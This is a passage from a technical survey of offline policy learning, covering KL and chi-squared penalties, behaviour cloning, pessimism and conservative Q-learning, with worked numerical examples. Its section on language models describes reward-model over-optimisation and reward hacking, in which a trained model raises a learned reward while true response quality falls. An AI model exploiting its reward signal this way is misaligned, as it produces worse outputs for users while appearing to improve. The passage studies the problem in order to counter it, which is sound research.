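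Some of the benefit of LASER's entropy term may come from how the decoder is trained. The decoder learns from points spread evenly across the ball, so choosing points evenly reproduces the logged behaviour. Maximum entropy in the ball therefore means acting like the old system, not choosing evenly among all possible actions. To separate the effect of spreading the policy from the effect of imitating the logged behaviour, Zhang, So and colleagues kept the entropy term but trained a decoder on unevenly spread points, so that an even choice no longer reproduced that behaviour. The final success rate was similar, which suggests that spreading the policy within the support has some value of its own, but they tested this on only one task.

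## Keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour

Many offline methods pull the policy towards the logging policy β, whereas an entropy term pulls it towards an even spread. They use β because the settings it chose most often are the ones with the most trials. Some methods subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from β. Others rule out settings that the log does not support, or train the policy partly to copy the logged choices. How well a penalty controls setting E depends heavily on its form.

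### The KL penalty

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are the same and infinite when π uses a setting that β never chose. The search maximises the predicted value minus τ KL(π‖β). The slope of this score with respect to π(a) is r̂(a) − τ log(π(a)/β(a)) − τ. As with entropy, the slope must be the same for every setting at the best policy, which gives

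$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta(a)\exp(\hat r(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \beta(b)\exp(\hat r(b)/\tau)}.$$

If the reference is the uniform distribution over n settings instead of β, the KL divergence becomes log n − H(π). Subtracting τ times this from the objective adds τH(π) and a constant. The entropy term is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

In the five-setting log at τ = 0.1, the exponential factor for E is 12.2 times the factor for A. Because E's logging probability is only 0.004, it still gets just 3.9% of the choices, compared with 70% under the entropy term. The policy's true value is 0.511, just below the logging policy's 0.514. At τ = 0.05, the factor for E is 148 times that for A, E's share rises to 28%, and the true value falls to 0.461.

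A stronger penalty prevents this loss but brings almost no gain. The best temperature is about 0.3, where the true value is 0.5147, compared with 0.5142 for the logging policy.

### The chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence uses the squared difference between the importance weight and 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \beta(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)^2 = \sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)} - 1.$$

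The last sum also appears in the formula for effective sample size, n/(1 + χ²), so penalising the χ² divergence directly penalises a low effective sample size.

With a penalty of τ/2 times the divergence, the slope of the score is r̂(a) − τ(π(a)/β(a) − 1), plus a constant that the halving and the requirement to sum to 1 absorb. Setting the slope equal to a common value λ for every setting in use gives

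$$\pi(a) = \beta(a)\max\left(0,\;1+\frac{\hat r(a)-\lambda}{\tau}\right),$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If no setting drops to zero, λ is the log's overall success rate, 0.517. At τ = 0.05, E's probability is then 0.004 × (1 + 0.233/0.05), or 2.3%, and the policy's true value is 0.519.

| Temperature | E's share, KL | True value, KL | E's share, chi-squared | True value, chi-squared |
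|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.515 | 0.9% | 0.515 |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.511 | 1.3% | 0.517 |
| 0.05 | 28% | 0.461 | 2.3% | 0.519 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.301 | 5.1% | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.300 | 9.3% | 0.519 |

The same temperature gives the two penalties different strengths, so it is fairer to compare their best results. The chi-squared policy reaches a true value of 0.528 near τ = 0.017, well above the best KL result. It can still fail if the penalty is too weak. Its true value is 0.497 at τ = 0.005, and below about τ = 0.0008 it always picks E.

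The difference comes from how the ratio π(a)/β(a) grows with the prediction. Relative to the other settings, each rise of τ in predicted reward multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 under KL but adds only 1 under chi-squared. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most exp(1/τ) under KL and 1 + 1/τ under chi-squared. At τ = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21, so under chi-squared no prediction in that range could give E more than 8.4% of the choices. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves the same contrast, up to constants, for a penalty that combines the two divergences.

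### How errors on the log carry over to a new policy

Chi-squared also has a direct link to the accuracy of the reward model. Let e be the model's root-mean-square error over the log, so that e² = Σ β(a)ε(a)², where ε(a) is the error at setting a. The error in a policy's predicted value is the average of ε(a) under π, or equivalently the average of w(a)ε(a) under β, where w is the importance weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

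$$\big|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big| \le e\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)}.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states the inequality in this form. In the five-setting log, e is 0.033. The policy that always picks E has a limit of 0.52 and an actual error of 0.45. At τ = 0.05, the KL policy has a limit of 0.149 and an actual error of 0.128, and the chi-squared policy has a limit of 0.037 and an actual error of 0.011.

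The inequality holds for every policy at once, including one that a search has chosen because of its errors. Since e√(1 + χ²) is at most τ(1 + χ²)/2 + e²/(2τ), it follows that

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi) - \frac{\tau}{2}\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta) - \frac{e^2}{2\tau} - \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The last two terms do not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised score is the same as maximising a guaranteed lower limit on the true value.

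The KL penalty has a similar guarantee, but with τ log Σ β(a)exp(ε(a)/τ) as the constant. This is an exponential average of the errors, so a large error on one rarely logged setting can dominate it. In the five-setting log, halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the constant from 0.032 to 0.176, and E then contributes 97% of the sum. Ordinary regression keeps the average squared error small, but the exponential average can still be large.

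As with the entropy term, neither policy formula contains the number of trials, so at the same τ both penalties would count just as strongly against E if the log were a hundred times as long. The temperature should therefore fall as the log grows. Huang and colleagues' analysis sets it proportional to 1/√n when the practitioner knows nothing about how well the log covers good policies.

### How much coverage the penalties need

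Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study how many logged trials are needed to learn a policy with these penalties. They score a policy by its regularised value, which is its true average reward minus the penalty. The ideal policy has the highest regularised value, and the loss is how far the learned policy's regularised value falls below that maximum.

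Single-policy coverage means that the log covers the settings this ideal policy might choose, while all-policy coverage means that it covers those any candidate policy might choose. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio π(a)/β(a). In the five-setting example, the largest ratio for the ideal KL policy at τ = 0.1 is 1.4, at B. Across all policies, the largest is 250, for the policy that always picks E. A guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage can therefore hold for logs that leave many bad settings almost untested.

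Without a penalty, the loss typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. With a penalty, the objective curves downwards around its maximum. Small mistakes in the policy then reduce the objective by an amount proportional to their square, and the loss can fall as 1/n, which researchers call the fast rate.

With KL regularisation, the loss is at most 1/τ times the average squared reward error under a policy somewhere between the ideal and the learned one. If the model overrates E, this intermediate policy may pick E often, and the bound then depends on errors for settings the ideal policy rarely picks. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with pessimism, which lowers each prediction by an allowance for its uncertainty. When every prediction is below the true reward, a large error makes a setting less likely to be chosen. The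 average squared error is then greatest under the ideal policy, so the logged data need to cover only that policy. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some cases require a number of trials proportional to the ideal policy's coverage ratio, whatever the algorithm.

Regularising with a strongly convex divergence achieves the fast rate without pessimism or single-policy coverage. A function is strongly convex if its curvature never falls below some positive constant. The KL and chi-squared penalties each average a function f(w) of the importance weight w over the logged data. For KL, f(w) = w log w, whose curvature is 1/w and approaches zero as w grows. At a weight of 70, roughly what E has under the KL policy at τ = 0.05, the curvature is only 1/70, so small changes in the prediction move a lot of probability. For chi-squared, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, which is strongly convex because its curvature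 is always 1.

With this property, the loss depends only on the model's squared error on the log. For the chi-squared penalty in the five-setting example, this loss is at most e²/(2τ). At τ = 0.05, the limit is 0.011 and the regularised loss is 0.009. The KL policy has a regularised loss of 0.113 at the same temperature.

These fast rates apply to the regularised objective, not to raw reward. Even when computed from the true success rates instead of the logged ones, the chi-squared policy at τ = 0.5 earns 0.516, while always picking B earns 0.55. The chi-squared policy still has no loss under the regularised objective. Chi-squared regularisation needs no coverage condition partly because it keeps both the learned policy and the ideal one close to β.

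A guarantee for raw reward brings coverage back. Applying the lower limit above to any comparison policy, with C equal to 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from β, shows that the learned policy earns at most

$$e\sqrt{C} + \frac{\tau C}{2} + \frac{e^2}{2\tau}$$

less than the comparison. The middle term is the cost of holding the search back, and the last is the cost of trusting a wrong model. For always picking B, C is 3.3. The best τ is then about 0.018 and the limit is 0.12, although the actual shortfall at that temperature is only about 0.02.

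Zhao and colleagues' simulations agree with the theory. Under KL regularisation, the loss remained clearly different across three logging policies of varying quality, while under chi-squared regularisation it became nearly the same for all three once the log was large. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the differences under KL also shrank as the log grew.

### Results from 2026

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the KL penalty has to be for the fast rate. For problems with S contexts and A settings, the threshold is a temperature τ of about √(SAC/n), where C is now the ideal policy's largest ratio to β. Above this threshold, the pessimistic algorithm's loss falls as SAC/(τn). Below it, the loss falls only as √(SAC/n), the ordinary slow rate. The paper also proves matching lower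 bounds for both cases, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems. For the five-setting log, the threshold is near τ = 0.085, but this figure is rough because the theory leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove that a version of Q-learning with KL can reach the fast rate without pessimism in problems with H decisions. The proof still assumes that the log covers the ideal policy, and the number of trials it requires contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/τ). With five decisions and τ = 0.1, that factor is e³⁰⁰, far more than any log could hold. Adding pessimism removes this factor. These trial counts are upper limits, so ordinary problems may need much less data, but without pessimism the guarantee has no practical use at such settings.

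### Forward KL and behaviour cloning

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives the forward KL divergence, Σ β(a)log(β(a)/π(a)). Averaging −log π(aᵢ | xᵢ) over the log estimates it up to a constant, without requiring the logging probabilities. Minimising this average is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the logged choices. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) used this average as a penalty for logs whose probabilities are missing.

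Ma and colleagues show that forward KL is approximately half the chi-squared divergence when π is close to β. The approximation breaks down for large importance weights, where the two penalties behave very differently. The policy that maximises predicted value under a forward KL penalty is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau\,\beta(a)}{\lambda - \hat r(a)},$$

with λ above the highest prediction. In the five-setting log at τ = 0.1, this policy gives E 57% of the choices and has a true value of 0.393, much worse than the ordinary KL policy. Forward KL mainly penalises neglect of the logged settings. Halving the probability of all the others costs at most τ log 2, or 0.07, while moving half the choices to E raises the predicted value by about 0.12.

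Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) obtained the first fast rates for this penalty in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. They too combine the penalty with pessimism and single-policy coverage, and the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak. They point out that forward KL stays finite when a policy uses settings that are absent from the log, so the search needs a separate restriction to logged settings.

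For continuous actions, a simpler form of cloning penalises squared distance from the logged action. The best-known example is TD3+BC, which Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu introduced in 2021. In one dimension, its policy μ maximises α times a rescaled predicted value, minus the average of (μ(s) − a)² over logged actions a. In each state, that average equals the squared distance from the mean logged action plus the variance of the logged actions, which the policy cannot change. The penalty therefore pulls the policy towards the mean action, which can be a poor choice. If half the logged drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean action steers into it.

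In the earlier straight-line model, the weight α determines how far the search moves from the anchor. The anchor is the middle of the logged range, x = 0.3, where the true value is 0.84. With the fitted slope of 1.6 and no rescaling, the search selects x = 0.3 + 0.8α. With α = 0.25, it selects the true peak, x = 0.5. With α = 0.5, it selects x = 0.7, where the true value is again 0.84, and with α = 0.875 it selects x = 1, where the true value is 0.

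### Support constraints and poor logging policies

A support constraint limits the policy to choices that appear in the log, but lets it make them more or less often than the logging policy did. BEAR, a 2019 method by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, approximates this by limiting the distance between small samples of actions from the two policies. BRAC, a framework from the same year by Yifan Wu and colleagues, instead subtracts a penalty for diverging from the logging policy, either only when choosing actions or also in the value targets. The in-sample softmax and LASER are later examples of support restrictions.

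Keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour limits improvement most when the logging policy was poor, because it can hold back a good setting even when the log contains enough data to measure it well. Suppose that in a log of 100,000 trials, the old system chose one setting 1% of the time. That setting has a success rate of 0.7, and every other setting has a rate of 0.5. The good setting has 1,000 trials, so the standard error of its estimated rate is about 0.015. At τ = 0.1, the KL policy still chooses it only 6.9% of the time, and the chi-squared policy 3.0%. A rule that excludes settings with fewer than 30 trials and then takes the best of the rest would choose it every time.

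A lower temperature would help here, but it affects every rare setting, including those with reliable predictions. Support constraints, by contrast, ignore how much data a permitted setting has. Even a constraint that requires a minimum number of trials treats a setting with 30 trials the same as one with 30,000, once both meet the minimum. With neural networks and continuous actions, the method must also estimate which actions the log supports, and the estimate can be wrong.

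### One step or several

One can also move the anchor during training, as well as change its strength. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, train a chain of policies. The first stays near the logged actions, as in TD3+BC, and each later one stays near its predecessor. Only the last policy is deployed. They split the total step size T, which equals α/2 for plain TD3+BC, equally between the policies.

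In the straight-line example, splitting the step would make no difference, because the slope is the same everywhere. When the slope changes along the way, two steps can reach places that no single step can. Choi and colleagues tested the idea on nine simulated-robot tasks, with four training runs for each. The table shows average scores (higher is better).

| Total step size T | One step (TD3+BC) | Two steps | Four steps |
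|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 41.4 |

Extra steps made little difference when the anchor was strong, but with a weaker anchor the single step often failed, while four steps scored well over a much wider range of anchor strengths. The benefit may come mainly from keeping the first policy closer to the log, which splitting the step does, rather than from moving the anchor. In these experiments, the first policy also supplies the actions for the value function's training targets. When Choi and colleagues anchored all the later policies to the first one instead of moving the anchor, the average score was 0.7 points higher, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

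In the middle range, the last policy in the four-step chain scored 9.1 points higher than the first. With a different training method, however, chains collapsed on two expert logs at T = 1.5, where a single step still did well. Taking several steps therefore makes the results less sensitive to the regularisation strength in some cases, but the strength still has to be chosen carefully.

### Language models trained against a learned reward

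The KL penalty is prominent in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the context, and a whole response is the setting. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward. The KL penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the language model before this training. If the reference model also generated the compared responses, it corresponds to β.

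The predicted reward can keep rising while response quality falls, a problem known as reward-model over-optimisation. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023 with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, then declined. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preferences also depart from human intent at higher KL budgets.

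Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They model the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain no more than σ√(2K) over the reference. The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. If each response suits a random prompt with probability p, the two limits together are

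$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons should raise it by only about 0.7. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Because the labels came from a model, the experiment does not show whether the same budget suits human preferences.

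A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons can still be over-optimised. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against language-model judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every model size than judges that answered directly. However, policies trained against the direct judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a larger reference judge. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Training was not strictly offline, because it kept generating new responses, but the judge stayed fixed while the policy moved away from the judge's training data. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning alone may not explain the difference.

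*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward model but does not correct the model. It also notes that some recent reasoning training omits the KL term, including one example that uses rule-based rewards, which need not be learned from preference data.

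Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how KL regularisation can fail. The log contains 1,000 comparisons between responses from the reference model. A safe response is worth 0.5 and makes up half the reference model's output. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/2,000 each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0, but the reward model has to learn which. Every other response is worth 0. About 14% of such logs contain neither rare response, and a reward model fitted to one of them may confuse the two.

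When this happens, the KL policy at τ = 0.072 picks the worthless rare response half the time and has a true value of 0.25. A chi-squared policy at τ = 0.032 picks it 0.9% of the time and has a true value of 0.496. Strengthening the KL penalty to τ = 0.145 raises the KL policy's true value to 0.470, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no KL strength works well.

χPO is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that doesn't train a separate reward model. If π is the best policy for some reward under the KL penalty, that reward must equal τ log w plus a constant for each prompt, where w is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. DPO substitutes this expression into the model of human preferences and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. χPO replaces log w with w + log w, which corresponds to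 adding the chi-squared and KL penalties together. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, because the reward of a response with zero probability could not be recovered from the policy.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's loss in raw reward relative to any comparison policy falls in proportion to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best penalty strength depends on quantities the practitioner does not know.

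The comparison of the two methods used a model with one billion parameters to summarise online posts. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty strength | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

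The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at DPO's usual settings (first row). χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, partly because it applies two penalties at the same nominal strength, which makes it more cautious than DPO in every row. The results therefore show that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen penalty strength, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

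Others have since extended the approach. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) applies the combined penalty to logs that contain numerical ratings as well as comparisons, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a broad family of divergences in place of KL. χPO's guarantee assumes that each response has a single underlying reward. Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single good policy is no longer enough for any algorithm if preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

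## Lowering the objective where data are scarce

The entropy, KL and chi-squared penalties act on the policy, and none of their formulas includes the number of trials. Pessimism instead changes the objective by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each setting's predicted reward. The allowance is larger for settings with fewer trials in the log, and the search chooses the setting with the highest reduced prediction. In the five-setting log, this is B, the best setting. However, a pessimistic search also passes over good settings that the old system rarely tried, and theorists disagree about whether pessimism is the better choice in general.

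### A lower bound for each setting

The simplest pessimistic objective is the lower confidence bound,

$$\underline{r}(a) = \hat r(a) - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where nₐ is the number of trials of setting a, σ is the standard deviation of a single reward and z is the number of standard errors to subtract. With σ = 0.5 and z = 2, the deduction is 1/√nₐ.

| Setting | Trials | Logged rate | Deduction | Lower bound | True rate |
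|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.459 | 0.50 |
| B | 300 | 0.54 | 0.058 | 0.482 | 0.55 |
| C | 80 | 0.55 | 0.112 | 0.438 | 0.52 |
| D | 16 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| E | 4 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.30 |

The new objective is still linear in the policy's probabilities, so the search still puts all the probability on one setting, which is now B. B's score of 0.482 is below its true rate of 0.55. The choice of z does not need to be careful, because the search picks B for any z from 0.95 to 4.7. It picks E below that range and A, the setting with the most trials, above it.

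The deduction depends on how many trials a setting has, not on their share of the log, so it is small for a rare setting with plenty of data. In the previous section's log of 100,000 trials, the KL policy rarely chose the one setting with a success rate of 0.7. That setting has 1,000 trials and a lower bound of 0.668, well above the 0.5 of the others, so a pessimistic search always chooses it.

Two standard errors may not be enough when there are many settings. If the other logged rates stay as they are, E can still beat B by succeeding in all four of its trials, which gives it a lower bound of 0.50. The chance of this is 0.8%, compared with 8.4% for winning the plain search. With 20 settings like E, the chance that at least one does this is 15%. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses z = √(2 log(K/δ)) standard errors, where K is the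 number of settings and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the bounds fails. At δ = 0.05, z is 3.0 for five settings and 4.5 for a thousand.

The deduction also depends on σ. Using the largest possible value is safe but can make the deduction larger than necessary. For a setting that succeeds 2% of the time, σ is 0.14, compared with a maximum of 0.5, so the deduction could be less than a third as large. The difference can be greater in sequential problems, where the range of possible returns grows with the number of steps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls deductions based on that range overly pessimistic and recommends using the estimated variance. But a variance estimated from a few trials can be far too small. Four successes in four trials give an estimated variance of zero, which would remove E's deduction.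 Variance-based bounds therefore include a second deduction, proportional to 1/nₐ, that does not depend on the estimated variance.

### Shrinkage and the cost of caution

Shrinkage, the remedy that Smith and Winkler recommended for the optimiser's curse, also changes the objective, but it pulls poorly covered settings towards an average instead of below it. Adding m imaginary trials with a success rate of 0.5 to each setting gives

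$$\tilde r(a) = \frac{n_a\,\hat r(a) + 0.5\,m}{n_a + m}.$$

With m = 20, E scores 0.542, C 0.540 and B 0.538, so the search still picks E. With m = 40, B scores 0.535, C 0.533 and E 0.523, so the search picks B. The search switches from E to C at m = 22 and picks B for any m above 30.

The right m depends on how much the true rates vary. Forty imaginary trials suit a system whose true rates typically lie within about 0.08 of 0.5, and 20 suit one whose rates typically lie within about 0.11 of 0.5. A lower bound needs no assumption about this variation, but it gives up some average performance.

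Shrinkage and pessimism differ most for settings with no data. Shrinkage gives an untried setting a score of 0.5, so if every setting in the log had a success rate of 0.45, the search would pick an untried one. Pessimism uses a lower bound, which for an untried setting is the lowest possible reward, so the search never picks it unless every other setting scores equally low.

If E's true rate were 0.75, the same as its logged rate, the plain search would be right to pick E. The pessimistic search would still pick B, whose success rate is 0.20 lower, and so get 200 fewer successes over the next 1,000 trials. The same logged rate over 16 trials would have given E a lower bound of 0.50, enough for the pessimistic search to pick it, but the old system would have needed about 4,000 trials to try E 16 times.

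Whether E was worth the risk depends on how well such settings usually perform. Suppose E's true rate can only be 0.30 or 0.75. Three successes in four trials are 5.6 times as likely under the higher rate. E then has the higher expected reward if the prior probability of the higher rate was more than 18%. A lower bound does not account for this probability. It is better suited to a hospital that must avoid a harmful dose than to a company that can tolerate a few poor choices.

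### What pessimism guarantees

For a single decision, the guarantee takes one line. Suppose every prediction is within b(a) of the true reward, where b(a) is the deduction. Let a* be the best setting and â the one the pessimistic search picks. Then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2\,b(a^*).$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the predictions, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The loss is at most twice the deduction for the best setting, which is 0.115 in the five-setting log. E's large uncertainty does not affect this bound. For the plain search, the same argument limits the loss only to b(a*) + b(â), which is 0.56 when the search picks E.

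Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this to problems with H decisions. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each step h it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \widehat{\mathbb{E}}\big[r + \hat V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a),$$

where the hat on the expectation means that it comes from the log, and Γ is the deduction. Online learners often add a bonus of the same form to uncertain choices, because trying them brings information. Offline, as Kim and colleagues put it, there are zero further rounds of data collection, and Jin and colleagues simply reverse the sign.

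Their proof splits the loss into parts. Let ι be the amount by which Q̂ falls short of the value that a correct calculation from V̂ at the next step would give. A negative ι means that the estimate is too high. The loss of the learned policy π̂ relative to the best policy π* is

$$-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;+\; (\text{optimisation error}),$$

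and the optimisation error is never positive if the policy always takes the action with the highest Q̂. When the plain search picks E in the five-setting log, the terms are 0.45, 0.01 and −0.21, which add up to the loss of 0.25. Jin and colleagues call the first term spurious correlation, because it comes from choices that looked good by chance. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, then ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. The first term can no longer be positive, and the loss is at most

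$$2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The guaranteed limit on the loss depends only on the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues require that the logged trials come from the same process the new policy will face, and that Γ bounds the error. They do not require the log to cover every action or the new policy to stay close to the old one, and the old system could even have changed its policy over time. For linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, they construct such a Γ and prove that no method can do better by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. If the log misses the best policy's path, the guarantee still holds but may allow a very large loss.

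The requirement on Γ fails when the model has the wrong form. In the earlier straight-line example with a million trials and σ = 0.5, the prediction at x = 1 is about 1.95 too high. Two standard errors are only 0.012, so a pessimistic search still chooses x = 1.

The choice of action also depends on how a method combines its uncertainties. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two actions, x and y, and two value functions that both fit the log. The first function assigns 1 to x and 0 to y, and the second assigns 0.49 to x and 0.51 to y. One form of pessimism picks the action with the best worst case, which is x. Another picks the value function with the lower maximum, which is the second, and then takes that function's best action, y. Choosing y loses 1 if the first function is correct,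 whereas choosing x loses only 0.02 if the second is correct. The two forms agree when each setting has its own interval, as in the five-setting log, but they can disagree for a neural network, because its errors at different actions are linked.

### When optimism does as well

Xiao and colleagues question whether pessimism is better in general. They study single decisions among a finite number of settings, each with at least one trial. Their rule picks the setting with the highest value of

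$$\hat r(a) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

which is pessimistic when c is negative, greedy when c is zero and optimistic when c is positive. They fix the trial counts and ask how large the loss can be over all possible reward distributions. No rule can guarantee much less than about 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest trial count, and every rule of this form with a moderate c comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit. By this worst-case standard, pessimism, greed and optimism are nearly equal.

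This is consistent with the guarantee from Jin and colleagues. The two results measure success differently, and the bound from Jin and colleagues is also large in the worst case for pessimism, where the best setting has the fewest trials in the log. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that does as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best alternative on some other problem.

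Which rule works best depends on which settings the old system tried. If it tried good settings often and left bad ones untested, a pessimistic rule picks a good, well-tested setting, while an optimistic rule picks a bad one. If it tried only the bad settings often, an optimistic rule works better. In simulations with 100 settings, the pessimistic rule had the lowest loss when the old system mostly chose the best or a nearly best setting and spread its remaining trials evenly. The optimistic rule had the lowest loss when the old system rarely tried the nearly best settings.

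The second situation should be less common, because it requires the old system to test all the bad settings well and neglect the good ones. Xiao and colleagues quantify this by giving unlimited trials to a random subset of m of the K settings and a single trial to each of the others. The upper bound on the loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 1 − m!(K − m)!/K!. That is 50% when one of two settings is well covered and 90% when three of five are. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss. Old systems usually favoured settings that someone had reason to think were good, which makes pessimism more attractive than a random subset would suggest.

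One proposed criterion favours pessimism. It compares a rule's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best setting's value, so failure counts for less when the log barely covers that setting. This is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to make the best use of a log, but it discounts the cases in which pessimism does worst.

### Penalising disagreement in an ensemble

A neural network has no trial count for each action, so practitioners often replace the standard error with the disagreement between several networks. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a recent version:

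1. Train ten networks on the same log. Each predicts 32 quantiles of the return, so it learns the whole distribution and not just the average.
2. For each logged step, take the average of the ten predictions for the next state and action, and the standard deviation of the ten predictions for the current ones. Slowly updated copies of the networks supply both, which keeps the deduction from changing too fast.
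3. Train every network towards the logged reward plus γ times that average, minus c times that standard deviation.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the average prediction across networks and quantiles.

The deduction is subtracted at every step and accumulates as an error does. With γ = 0.99, a constant deduction of 0.01 per step lowers the final estimate by 1, so even a small c can make a large difference over a long horizon. Iwaki and Osogami tried values of c from 0.1 to 0.9 and found 0.5 best. In the five-setting log, which has no later steps, E would still rank first at c = 0.5, with 0.64. B ranks first only when c exceeds about 1.1.

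The deduction varies across quantiles because extreme outcomes are harder to estimate. For a bell curve, the standard error of the 1st percentile is three times that of the median. An earlier method, CODAC, subtracts the same amount from every quantile. On a simulated inventory task, the only one tested, the varying deduction did better over ten training runs with a log that mixed an expert's decisions with random ones.

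A common alternative is to use the lowest prediction. With ten independent, normally distributed predictions, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Either way, the penalty works only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not estimate uncertainty at all. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes down high values and pushes up the values of logged actions:

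$$\min_{\hat Q}\;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{\hat Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(\hat Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

All averages are over the logged data. The last term is the ordinary fit to the target y, the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, logged or not. If an unlogged action has an inflated value, that value raises the first average but not the second, so training lowers it.

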